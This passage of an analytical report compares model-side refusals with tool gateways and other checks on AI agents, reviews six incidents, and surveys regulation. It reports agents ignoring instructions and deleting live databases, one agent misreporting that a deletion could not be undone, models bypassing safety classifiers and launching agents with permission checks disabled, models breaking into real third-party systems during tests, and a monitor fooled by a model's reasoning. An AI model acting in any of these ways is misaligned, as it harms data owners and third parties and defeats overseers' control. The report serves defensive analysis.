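Most of these numbers come from the companies that sell the models. Snyk's *How We Evaluate Model Risk* says there is too little comprehensive outside testing, though Snyk has its own evaluation to promote.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. In a general audit of Mythos 5.2's behaviour, Anthropic looked for signs of this inside the model. In 43% of transcripts, it found evidence that the model treated the situation as a test and let that affect a substantive choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) says that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The audit was not about hidden instructions, but it is a reason to be cautious about assuming that any refusal rate measured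 in tests will hold in real use. A list of approved accounts works the same way whether or not anyone is testing it.

### What a model can judge that a gateway cannot

Suppose a clerk tells the office agent to split a £4,800 bill from Harlow Paper into five payments of £960 "so that Maria doesn't have to approve it", and makes up an invoice number for each. The gateway receives five small payments to an approved account, and `payments-v7` allows all of them. But the model has read the clerk's reason and can refuse. The company could add a rule that totals each supplier's payments over a week, but someone would first have to anticipate that a bill might be split this way.

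A gateway that checks tool calls one at a time can't detect a harmful purpose that only becomes clear over several requests. A user might ask an agent for a colleague's working hours, then their home address, then the make of their car. Each is an ordinary search with a permitted tool, but together they look like stalking. A model can raise concerns during such a conversation, and Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 tends to do so earlier than previous models, for instance by asking what a requested item is for before starting work on it.

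The provider can also act on what it learns about a customer. Anthropic lets vetted organisations use Mythos, which has looser limits on biology and cybersecurity, and gives everyone else Fable. If an account keeps asking for help with break-ins, the provider can close it.

However, a model cannot verify most of what it reads. The clerk could leave out the remark about Maria, or spread the payments over five separate conversations. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorisation it can't check somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does. A gateway is better placed to check who the user is because it takes their identity from a signed login, so typing "I'm the CFO" has no effect.

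### The two side by side

| | Check in a gateway or harness | Safeguard in the model or its provider's service |
|---|---|---|
| Information it has | The call, its arguments and the user's login; a harness also has the conversation | The conversation and tool results; a provider can also compare customers |
| Actions it reaches | Those that cross the check in a form it can read | Anything the model itself has to request or write, with any tool |
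| Who can remove it | The company running the agent, and sometimes the user | The provider, for a hosted model; anyone with the skill to retrain it, for a downloaded one |
| How it errs | The same way each time, usually where a rule is missing or too broad | Unpredictably, so repeating an attack may work |
| How fast it can change | Minutes, for one company's rule | Slower, especially if it needs retraining, but every customer gets the change |
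| Open-weight models | Works with any model, if the operator installs it | Refusal training comes with the model; the provider's filters and account bans do not |

A model's unpredictable errors help an attacker who can try many times. An email that succeeds against 0.1% of agents will succeed once, on average, if a thousand agents read it, and sending a thousand emails costs almost nothing. If a gateway's rule blocks the payment the attacker wants, it blocks it for all thousand agents. But an attacker who finds a gap in the rule can use it every time until someone fixes it.

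Both kinds of safeguard also block some legitimate work. Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filters will keep blocking some harmless requests, and says it chose a wider safety margin because the model is more capable.

A company can change a gateway's rule between one payment and the next, but writing a good rule takes longer. Hastily written rules tend to fail by blocking ordinary work. When Zhang and colleagues had models write ActGov's rules in five automatic rounds, with less data and no human review, at most 0.7% of attacks succeeded. But the best set of rules let an agent finish only 53% of ordinary tasks, compared with 60% under the reviewed rules, and the sets written by two other models let it finish only about 30%.

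The provider decides when a model changes, and a change can weaken its safeguards. Opus 5 refused 93.8% of harmful computer tasks, while the newer Mythos 5.1 refused 85.7%, though it did better on malicious coding. A company that upgraded for its programmers might not notice that the new model refused fewer harmful computer tasks.

A gateway's rules stay in place when the model changes. In ActGov's tests with four models, between 3.6% and 11.1% of attacks in the AgentDyn benchmark succeeded without a defence. With the same rules in front of each model, at most 0.7% did.

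This makes a gateway more valuable to a company that runs an open-weight model, which may be cheaper but has no provider monitoring it. Two of Uppala's three models were open-weight, and the proxy worked equally well on them. However, a criminal with a private harness would leave the proxy out.

### Using both

If the two safeguards fail independently, a short formula gives the share of dangerous actions that get past both. Let *m* be the share that the model stops, *c* the share of the remainder that reaches the gateway in a form it can check, and *d* the share of those that the gateway stops. Then the share left over is

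(1 − *m*)(1 − *cd*)

A model that stops 90% of attempts, which is close to Mythos 5.1's refusal rate for malicious coding, lets 100 of every 1,000 through. If the gateway receives 30% of those 100 and stops 90% of what it receives, it stops 27, and 73 succeed. If it receives 90% of them, it stops 81, and 19 succeed. The table gives the share that succeeds, with *d* at 0.9 throughout.

| | Gateway receives 30% | Gateway receives 90% |
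|---|---|---|
| Model stops nothing | 73% | 19% |
| Model stops 90% | 7.3% | 1.9% |
| Model stops 99% | 0.73% | 0.19% |

Coverage matters more here than the quality of the rules. At 30% coverage, replacing the gateway's rules with perfect ones would reduce the remainder only from 7.3% to 7.0%. Raising coverage to 90% with the existing rules would reduce it to 1.9%. A company with a decent payment policy should therefore work next on closing off the other routes to the bank.

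The formula can mislead a company that measures each safeguard separately and multiplies the results. With *m*, *c* and *d* all at 0.9, the model misses 10% of attacks and the gateway misses 19%, so multiplying gives 1.9% that get past both. That figure is correct only if attacks that get past the model are exactly as likely as other attacks to get past the gateway. The true figure could be anywhere from zero, if the gateway stops every attack the model misses, to 10%, if it stops none of them.

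The model and the gateway are likely to miss some of the same attacks. The compiled helper in the simulated law office fooled Claude Opus 5 because the model couldn't read it, and a gateway couldn't have read it either. An attacker who knows about both safeguards will look for an action that neither would flag. If half of the hundred attempts that get past the model are scripts like that helper, *c* for those hundred is at most 0.5, and at least 55 of the original 1,000 attempts succeed instead of 19.

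One safeguard can also weaken another. When Fable 5.1's classifier detects a risky cybersecurity request, it passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the test with the stronger coding attacker, about 64% of requests went to Opus 4.8. All the successful attacks were among those requests, and none were among the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. In the browser test, sessions that switched to an older model made up 16% of attempts but 21 of the 29 successful attacks. The switch made no difference on Gray Swan's public benchmark, so the effect depends on the attack. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

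A model can also reduce coverage by working around the checks. While monitoring internal use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found rare cases of the model bypassing safety classifiers or broken permission hooks, which are checks that a harness runs before a tool call. In very rare cases, it started other agents with their permission checks switched off. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored, and the model was trying to finish the user's task. But an agent determined enough to ignore its instructions is also the most likely to look for a way around the gateway.

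Checks outside the model can also cover its weaknesses. Haiku did worst when people claimed authority they didn't have, and a proxy that checks logins stops those attempts. A company gets more from a gateway whose rules cover things the model is known to do badly, such as confirming who is asking and whether an account number is genuine.

The safest way to find out how much gets past both these checks and the model's safeguards is to test them together. Anthropic did this in the browser test, where none of 1,100 attempts succeeded with auto mode on. Even if the attempts were independent, that result would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.3%. The uncertainty is larger because the attempts were ten tries at each of 110 scenarios. The testers had also developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7.

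## Where could real incidents have been stopped?

Professional testers wrote the attacks in that browser test, so its results depend on what they thought to try, whereas real incidents include failures nobody planned. In six cases from 2025 and 2026, a tool gateway would probably have stopped little of the harm, because the harmful step usually took another route or looked normal. Keys with narrower permissions, network limits and rules at the receiving service would have done more.

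### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from Replit, which also hosts the software its customers build. The project was under a freeze on all changes, and the agent had instructions not to proceed without human approval. It still deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025).

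The freeze seems to have been only an instruction to the model. Nothing prevented the agent from changing live data while it worked on the app. The agent's account of the damage was also unreliable. It told Lemkin he could not roll back the deletion, but he recovered the data himself.

Replit's chief executive responded by announcing separate databases for development and live use. Replit now says the agent cannot modify the live database and reads it through a read-only copy. The agent can still change the structure of the development database, and those changes reach the live one when the user publishes the app. Replit flags any change that could remove data and waits for the user's approval. This protection presumably does not cover an outside database whose password the user has added to the project.

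Nine months later, a different coding agent deleted live data belonging to PocketOS, which makes booking software for car-rental firms. The agent was Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, according to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS's founder, Crane. While working on a test copy of the system, the agent ran into a login problem and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It searched for a key, found one in an unrelated file and sent the deletion request straight to Railway, the company that hosted the database. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test copy.

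The agent broke the written safety rules PocketOS had given it. Railway's dashboard held deletions for 48 hours so users could undo them, but its API deleted volumes immediately. Railway also offered an MCP server with a fixed set of tools and short-lived keys. The agent didn't use that server, so a gateway in front of it would have received no request.

Crane had created the key to manage web addresses. He says that nothing warned him it could also delete data, and that Railway's keys could not be restricted. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replies for Railway that narrower keys existed, but concedes that the process for creating a key did not make that option obvious. Either way, the agent found a key that could do far more than its job required.

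Cursor could probably have stopped the deletion with a fixed rule, because the command contained the operation's name in plain text. But users often remove such checks. According to The Daily WTF, a blog about programming mistakes, Cursor stops asking for approval to use an outside MCP tool once the user adds that tool to an allowlist.

Railway recovered all the data. A week after the incident, it announced that deletions through its API now take 48 hours to become permanent (Railway, 2026). The delay protects customers whichever harness they use and whichever key an agent finds. It suits deletions better than payments, since a bank can't always recall a transfer two days later. An agent can still misuse a tool that the MCP server permits, and the server offers no protection if the agent finds a more powerful key in a file, so Abdelwahab's claim that the server's fixed tools make it impossible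 for an agent to "go rogue" is too strong.

### An email tool that copied its users' messages

Postmark, a company that sends email for other businesses, says that someone published a fake MCP server under its name on NPM. The first 15 versions were clean, but the next one, 1.0.16, secretly blind-copied users' emails to an outside address. The security company Koi published its findings on 25 September 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*, and a public malware database listed the package the next day (OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025)).

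The agents did what their users asked. If the office agent had used this server to tell Harlow Paper that its money was on the way, the tool call would have contained Harlow Paper's address and nothing suspicious. Postmark describes a backdoor in the package, so the server presumably added the extra recipient after the harness and any gateway had passed the call on. The harness and gateway logs would show a normal email.

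Koi Security complains that agents use such tools with no review process. But having a person approve each message would not have helped much here, because the request would have shown only the intended recipient. The extra recipient probably appeared later, in the logs of the service that sent the email. Postmark advises anyone who used the package to check those logs.

Forced egress probably wouldn't have stopped the copying either, because the blind copy could leave through the same approved email service as the original. That service could restrict recipients, but this is practical only if the agent emails a short list of people.

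The best opportunity to stop the fake Postmark server came before anyone installed it. Postmark had not published an MCP server on NPM, so asking Postmark would have exposed the fake at its first version. Reading the code once would not have been enough, because the early versions were harmless. Comparing the package with a stored fingerprint would have shown that version 1.0.16 was different, but someone would still have had to read the new code and spot the extra recipient.

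### The AI tool in the Binance theft

Thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026, using a fake job interview, a tampered developer tool and one of Binance's internal AI tools, according to *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026). *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that they had access to engineers' computers for months, used the AI tool to reach the systems that control Binance's wallets, and then withdrew money for nearly four hours.

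According to a security expert interviewed in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Binance's own AI tools became part of the attack. If those tools could reach systems that the engineers' own logins could not, restricting them would have closed a route to the wallets. If they had only the engineers' permissions, the thieves could probably have done the same work by hand, though perhaps more slowly.

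A gateway might also have accepted the thieves' requests as genuine, since they came from real engineers' computers. Cabral (2026) reports in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn* that Binance has since rebuilt systems and withdrawn the affected engineers' credentials. These steps suggest that the engineers' access mattered as well as the AI tool.

A limit on withdrawals from the wallets themselves could have reduced the loss however the thieves got in, provided they couldn't change the limit. They took an average of about $1.6 billion an hour. If, for example, the wallets had released at most $100 million at once and another $100 million each hour, the thieves could have taken at most $500 million in four hours. At a large exchange, a limit that low would probably delay some customers who make very large withdrawals.

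### Espionage through Claude Code

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group of attackers who ran the agent themselves. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. The attackers used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, and Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work.

The group's system had many features of a well-run agent deployment. It used separate MCP servers for different kinds of tools, and Claude kept written records of each stage. People approved the most important steps, including the move from scouting a target to breaking in and the choice of which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. The attackers ran these controls for their own purposes, so they had no reason to add a rule against espionage.

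Claude's training was one obstacle the attackers could not remove, so they deceived the model. They claimed to work for security firms testing defences, and they split the operation into tasks that each looked legitimate on their own. A gateway that checked one call at a time would have had the same difficulty recognising the attack, even if an honest company had run it.

Anthropic eventually detected the campaign because the activity went on for so long. Over the next ten days it banned accounts as it found them and notified organisations that the group had attacked. By then the group had broken into a handful of them. At the campaign's peak, Claude was carrying out several operations a second. Legitimate software often works at this rate, which no person could match, so a simple rate limit at the provider would also have caught many legitimate customers.

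Anthropic does not explain why most of the other attempts failed. The targets' own defences may have stopped some of them, and Claude also made the attackers' work harder by giving them stolen passwords that turned out not to work. Anthropic could monitor only the group's use of Claude.

### Claude models that broke out of an exercise

In 2026 Anthropic discovered that four of its models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, the model had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but it did. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests.

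Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI that ran on 15 real systems. The model then used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's systems. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

In the fourth case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its task impossible and tried to end the run, but the stop command did not work because of a fault in the harness. The model tried to give up seven more times. Between these attempts, it searched for other machines and broke into one that belonged to a third party.

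Anthropic had full transcripts of all these runs, but nobody was monitoring them live. It began searching them only in July, after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident. The first search covered 141,006 runs and still missed the Opus 4.6 case, which dated from January. Two of the affected organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them.

Closing the network connection would have been the simplest remedy, and Anthropic believes it would have prevented all four incidents. McKerchar's *When AI doesn't know the target is real* also treats containment as the main lesson. But containment can fail, as it did when OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated environment by exploiting an unknown flaw. It is also not always an option. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in a separate AISI test after the testers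 had deliberately given it internet access. A test like that needs a check on where the model connects and what it does there.

Anthropic later ran several of its monitors on the transcripts of the first three incidents. Auto mode's classifier would have blocked these shares of each model's actions:

| Model | Actions blocked |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 66% |
| Opus 4.7 | 55% |
| Internal research model | 7% |

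Anthropic thinks this would have been enough to stop the harm in the first two cases. When it restarted Mythos 5 from the point where it was blocked, the model often tried a similar action and was blocked again. The low figure for the research model may have come from an exception in the classifier's instructions, which tell it not to block the intended activities of such exercises. The attack on a real company looked much like the exercise.

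The filters that Anthropic puts around its public models to stop cyberattacks would have blocked all three runs within the first 7,000 tokens, before the models had done anything wrong, because the instructions described an attack exercise. Even when Anthropic scored only the models' actions, the filters flagged more than 40% of turns in each run, many of them before the model had reached the internet. The filters would have prevented the break-ins, but they would also have made the test impossible, so Anthropic leaves them out of such tests.

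Another monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. The model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor accepted this. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning and left only the instructions, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. A gateway never receives the reasoning, so it can't be misled by it. But for the research model, the monitor raised an alarm only because the model had written that it caused harm. Checking each transcript both with and without the reasoning would probably work best.

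PyPI's security systems removed the malicious package after about an hour, but the 15 systems had already run it. A company that waited a day before installing new packages would have avoided it. The security company that Mythos 5 broke into could hardly do that, because its scanner installs new packages to check them for malware. Running the scanner without access to any useful credentials would have been safer.

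Better instructions might also have helped. When Anthropic replayed part of the Opus 4.7 run with a note saying that access to the real company was prohibited, the model left the company alone. Without the note, it took some action against the company about 69% of the time. A note is worth adding, but it doesn't replace closing the connection, because the agents at Replit and PocketOS ignored clear instructions.

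Newer models behave better but are still unreliable. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs and Mythos 5.1 did in 33%. The simulation was designed to provoke such behaviour, so these rates are probably higher than in normal use.

### The cases compared

Most entries in this table are inferences about checks that were not in place, and those for Binance are the least certain. "Review" means checking a tool or package before installing it.

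| Case | Harness | Tool gateway | Review | Limits on keys or network | Model or its provider | Service that received the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit deletion | Yes, by enforcing the freeze | Only if database commands went through it | No | Yes | Model ignored instructions | Made recovery possible |
| PocketOS deletion | Yes, with a rule against deletions | No | No | Yes | Model ignored instructions | Yes, with a delay |
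| Fake email server | No | No | Yes, for every update | Probably not | No | Only with a list of permitted recipients |
| Binance theft | Depends on the tool's access | Depends on the tool's access | Possibly, for the tampered tool | Probably | Unclear | Could have limited the loss |
| Espionage campaign | No, attackers ran it | No, attackers ran it | No | No, attackers ran the system | Provider stopped it after some break-ins | Possibly |
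| Claude test incidents | In two of three replays | Only if all traffic went through it | Only for the PyPI package | Yes | Yes, but filters would have stopped the tests too | Possibly, with stronger passwords |

No row has a clear "yes" for the tool gateway, partly because three of the cases involved coding agents or hacking exercises, which rely heavily on shells and direct connections. A gateway could do much more to oversee an invoice agent that can pay suppliers only through `pay_supplier`.

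Successful checks also rarely make the news. If gateways stopped 95 of every 100 dangerous actions, the public would hear mainly about the other five. A company whose gateway refuses a payment to a fraudster has little reason to announce it, and may never learn that the request was fraudulent. These cases can therefore show how checks fail, but not how often they fail.

Anthropic's much larger search does not establish that rate either. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. These transcripts included training runs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity, so four incidents in 481 million is weak evidence of how often such incidents happen with agents at work in companies.

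The cases also don't show how much legitimate work the same checks would have blocked. A rule against deleting storage volumes would have prevented the deletion at PocketOS, but it might also interrupt a programmer who deletes test volumes every day. A company can estimate how often its gateway wrongly blocks or allows its own agents' calls by having someone review random samples of refused and allowed calls.

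## Who could be required to run these checks?

The office agent's company could review a sample of its gateway's decisions every month, but few rules would require it to. Existing laws and the main US bills mostly place duties on companies that develop or use AI, while the makers of harnesses, gateways and registries mostly get advice. A government could give these makers duties too, but regulating the services that carry out high-stakes actions, such as banks, would probably be easier.

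### Who could carry a duty

| Party | What it can do | Why it might not do it unprompted |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Refuse requests, monitor use across customers, close accounts | Wrong refusals lose customers, and it often can't tell what a customer has authorised |
| Harness maker | Ship checks and logs that are on by default | Users dislike interruptions and can switch to another harness |
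| Gateway operator | Log, limit and block the calls it receives | It enforces the rules its customer chooses, and the customer may choose none |
| Registry | Review tools, remove bad ones, warn people who installed them | Review is expensive, and a free listing brings in no money to pay for it |
| Company deploying the agent | Choose the agent's tools, keys and spending limits | The work costs money now and prevents a loss that may never happen |
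| Service that receives the action | Confirm who is asking, delay or refuse the action | Extra steps annoy customers, who may bear the loss anyway |

Some deployers restrict their agents without being legally required to. GovTech, which builds digital services for Singapore's government, at first barred its coding agents from using external MCP servers. During that time it built central logging and a way to connect to approved tools, according to Rajah & Tann's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies*. By default, the drug company MSD keeps agents built into its vendors' software from acting outside that software. It is also adding policy checks at its gateway before it lets its most autonomous agents run.

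Both are large organisations that Singapore chose as examples of good practice, so they are weak evidence about a small company with one accountant. The case for a law is also stronger when other people bear the loss. The car-rental firms that relied on PocketOS, for example, had no say in how it ran its coding agent.

### Europe's duties on records and oversight

The EU's AI Act sets detailed logging and human oversight duties only for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 14 requires the systems to be designed so that people can oversee and stop them, and deployers must assign competent people to do this.

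None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for those built into products, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. The delay was partly meant to give companies time to get the technical standards they need to comply.

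These duties would probably not apply to the office agent even in 2028. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among the high-risk uses, but paying suppliers is not one of them. If the company also used the agent to screen job applicants, the duties would apply to that work.

The Act places duties on providers, deployers, importers and distributors of AI systems, according to the law firm Cooley. A gateway that only forwards calls and applies fixed rules is probably not an AI system, so its operator would not normally have these duties. Article 25 comes closer to covering such operators, because it applies to companies that supply a tool or service for use in a high-risk system. They must agree in writing to give the system's provider the information and technical access it needs. The article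 exempts suppliers that release their tools publicly under a free and open-source licence, which many MCP servers have.

### Guidance from Singapore and the United States

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists "tooling providers", such as those that offer MCP servers, as a separate group. But it keeps the deployer accountable for what the agent does. It advises deployers to ask outside suppliers for narrowly limited keys, an identity for each agent and logs of tool calls. If a supplier can't provide these, it advises the deployer to consider another product or give the agent less access.

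The framework recommends human approval before irreversible actions, such as payments. It recommends access controls over written instructions, and advises against using OpenClaw "as-is" in systems that handle financial transactions. Each agent should have an identity tied to a person or department, and users should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves.

Singapore's framework is voluntary, although organisations remain legally accountable for their agents, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. The framework's advice reaches toolmakers mainly through their customers. A bank can refuse to buy a gateway that keeps no logs, and the vendor may then add them, but a small company has much less influence.

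The US standards agency NIST is working on the related problem of how to identify an agent and whoever authorised it. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) sets out a draft project for NIST's cybersecurity centre, which builds example designs from commercially available technology. NIST (2026) took comments until 2 April on identifying, authorising and auditing agents, and on non-repudiation, which means having evidence that prevents someone from later denying that they authorised an action.

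The project would trace each action to an agent's identity and then to the person who gave it permission, according to Biometric Update. It would adapt existing login standards. Separately, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) planned sessions with the finance, health care and education sectors to inform possible guidance, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

None of this work requires anyone to run a check, but it could make a later law easier to follow. The EU's postponement shows how hard it is to set duties before the standards are ready.

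### China's guidelines and its response to OpenClaw

China's guidelines go further than the others in addressing the software around the model. Three government bodies issued them on 8 May 2026, and Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* translates them. They propose platforms where agents would register an identity and declare what they can do. They also call for traceable records in important uses, stronger security for extension tools, and early warnings about supply chain problems. They say platforms that distribute agents should have clear rules on who is responsible for what.

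The guidelines divide decisions into those only the user may make, those that need the user's authorisation, and those the agent may make alone. For sensitive sectors, regulators are to decide where companies may use agents and to introduce filing, testing and recalls. Office work falls into a lower-risk group that relies mostly on self-assessment and platforms' own rules. Under much of the text, officials are to "explore", "study" or "encourage" these measures, so a registry operator could not work out from the guidelines exactly what to do.

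In June, China introduced its first national standard for connecting agents, which gives them digital identities (Cao, *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*, 2026). In July, Baidu and other internet companies signed a voluntary pact on how agents handle personal data (TechNode, *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact*, 2026).

Chinese authorities moved faster on OpenClaw. By 11 March, government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, had received notices warning them not to install OpenClaw on office devices, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026). Guidance released on 22 March included separate advice for users, companies, cloud providers and developers. It advised users to run OpenClaw on a dedicated device or in an isolated environment, without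 administrator rights. It advised cloud providers to check and strengthen the machines they rent out and improve their supply-chain security, according to Newsgd's *China releases OpenClaw security guidance for users, cloud providers, developers*.

Cloud providers are a sensible choice to run these checks because they operate the machines they rent out, while OpenClaw's code has no central operator. A provider can give every customer who rents a machine a safer default set-up, but it cannot help people who run OpenClaw on their own laptops.

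*Are we human?* (Chen, 2026) reports that ByteDance and Alibaba moved to disable custom humanlike agents in their apps before China's rules on humanlike AI services took effect on 15 July. If the operator of a tool registry faced a similar deadline for these checks, it might also find it easier to remove a whole category of tools than to review each one.

Chinese courts may put pressure on developers too. The Supreme People's Court has adopted a fault-based approach to generative AI software, so a victim has to show more than harm. Under its official commentary, greater autonomy raises developers' and providers' duty of care relative to users, according to Yablonskaya (2026) in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*. The provider of an agent that pays suppliers on its own might therefore have to take more care than the provider of one that only drafts payments.

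### The bills before Congress

The three main US bills focus on advanced models and their developers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts as they stood on 4 December. Each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The comparison mentions no duty on gateways, tool servers or registries, but it is short and could have left out a minor provision. The sponsor of the original FRONTIER Act said the bill focused on "the largest developers and most advanced models", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

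The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, could affect the other layers indirectly by making developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If a Claude model running in Cursor deleted another company's data, Anthropic might have to pay, even though a different company made the harness. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that another proposal, the CLAIM Act, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers.

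A developer facing such claims could require harness makers to keep certain checks turned on, or offer its strongest models only through its own harness. Either step would spread checks without a direct duty on intermediaries. The second option would also make it harder for other harness makers to compete.

The SAFE AI Act would also let CAISI require AI companies to maintain "meaningful human oversight" as they develop frontier models. This requirement could cover the harnesses those companies use to run their own research agents. Most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

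### Duties on gateways and registries

Governments often regulate intermediaries because there are fewer of them than users. A few servers account for most measured downloads of agent tools, and one large gateway vendor may serve thousands of companies. Intermediaries often keep logs already and can change a rule quickly. Requiring them to run checks would also protect customers who would never write a policy themselves.

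But many of these programs are open source, and nobody operates them on the user's behalf. If the office agent's company downloads a free gateway and runs it on its own server, the company is the operator. A law could instead put the duty on whoever published the code, but that might be a volunteer who doesn't know who uses it, and volunteers might respond by no longer publishing.

Compulsory logs would also add to the privacy problem. A complete log of a personal agent's activity could include someone's health, finances and private messages. If gateways had to keep it for years, governments might later want it for other purposes. The law could require gateways to record only the tool, the time and the decision, but investigators would then learn less.

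Fixed costs would favour the largest vendors, which already have considerable power over their customers. Suppose every gateway needed a yearly audit costing £100,000. A vendor with 10,000 customers could recover that by charging each £10, while one with 50 customers would have to charge £2,000. Exempting small vendors would help competition but would let careless customers avoid the checks by choosing an exempt vendor.

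The most serious problem is that agents can use other routes. MCP calls made up only 1.4% of the tool calls in the largest public collection of coding sessions. Developers could avoid a law that applied only to MCP gateways by giving their agents a shell, and would often do so unintentionally. Activity could also move abroad, and no single government could cover most of the world's use. AISI estimated from download locations that about half of agent tool use is in the US, a fifth in Western Europe and 5% in China, though China's share may be higher because the download site it used serves mostly Western developers.

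These objections are strong enough to rule out a general duty to inspect agents' traffic. They are weaker against requiring commercial registries to publish a list of tools they have withdrawn for being malicious. Harnesses could check the list each day and warn their users, so the registry would not need to know who had installed what. This would not have protected the first victims of ClawHub's malicious skills, but the warnings could have prompted later users to remove their copies.

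### A duty where the money moves

A narrower law could apply only when a service receives a request for a high-stakes action, such as a payment. The bank would then have to confirm who was paying, get a person's approval for any new payee or unusually large amount, and keep a record. These requirements would apply whether the agent used a gateway, a script or a browser.

The rule would have to cover people's payments as well as agents', because a bank often can't tell whether the accountant or an agent is clicking in a logged-in browser. If the rule covered only declared agents, customers would also have a reason not to declare them. The approval would have to happen somewhere the agent can't reach, such as the accountant's phone.

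The EU already requires something similar for many online payments. Since 2019, its rules have generally tied a customer's approval to a particular amount and payee, so changing either invalidates the approval. But the rules exempt payees the customer has marked as trusted and some secure business payment systems. A company might well connect its agent to one of those systems, so regulators could start by checking whether the exemptions still make sense when software chooses the payee.

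Requiring approval only for new payees and large payments would keep the burden small. If the company pays 600 invoices a year and adds 30 suppliers, the accountant would approve 30 new payees and a few large payments. The accountant should then have enough attention left to notice that Harlow Paper's supposedly new account is in someone else's name.

The record could also be short. The bank already stores the amount and payee, and would add who approved the payment and, where possible, which agent requested it. It would not need the agent's conversation. Some banks can already tell agents' requests from their customers' own because they offer tools for agents, such as the MCP server that AISI says Griffin Bank publishes. NIST's work on identity could help other banks tell these requests apart.

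This duty would stop the fraudster's payment, but the company would still need its own rules against paying a bill twice or splitting it to avoid approval, because the payee in those cases is genuine.

The duty would have done little in most of the six real incidents. A rule limited to payments might have reduced the loss at Binance, if it included a cap on withdrawals from the exchange's own wallets. Extending it to hosting companies that delete customers' data would have covered PocketOS and probably Replit. Even the extended rule would not have affected the email tool, the espionage campaign or the Claude models that attacked real companies during tests. Lawmakers would also have to decide what counts as high-stakes for each extension, which is easy for a £50,000 transfer but much harder for an email.

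Cryptocurrency would be the largest gap in checks on payments. If an agent holds the key to a private wallet, no bank receives the request, and the network processes any transfer with a valid signature. The law could require exchanges to check customers who turn cryptocurrency into ordinary money, but the victim's wallet may already have been emptied by then. A company whose agent pays in cryptocurrency would therefore have to rely on its own controls.
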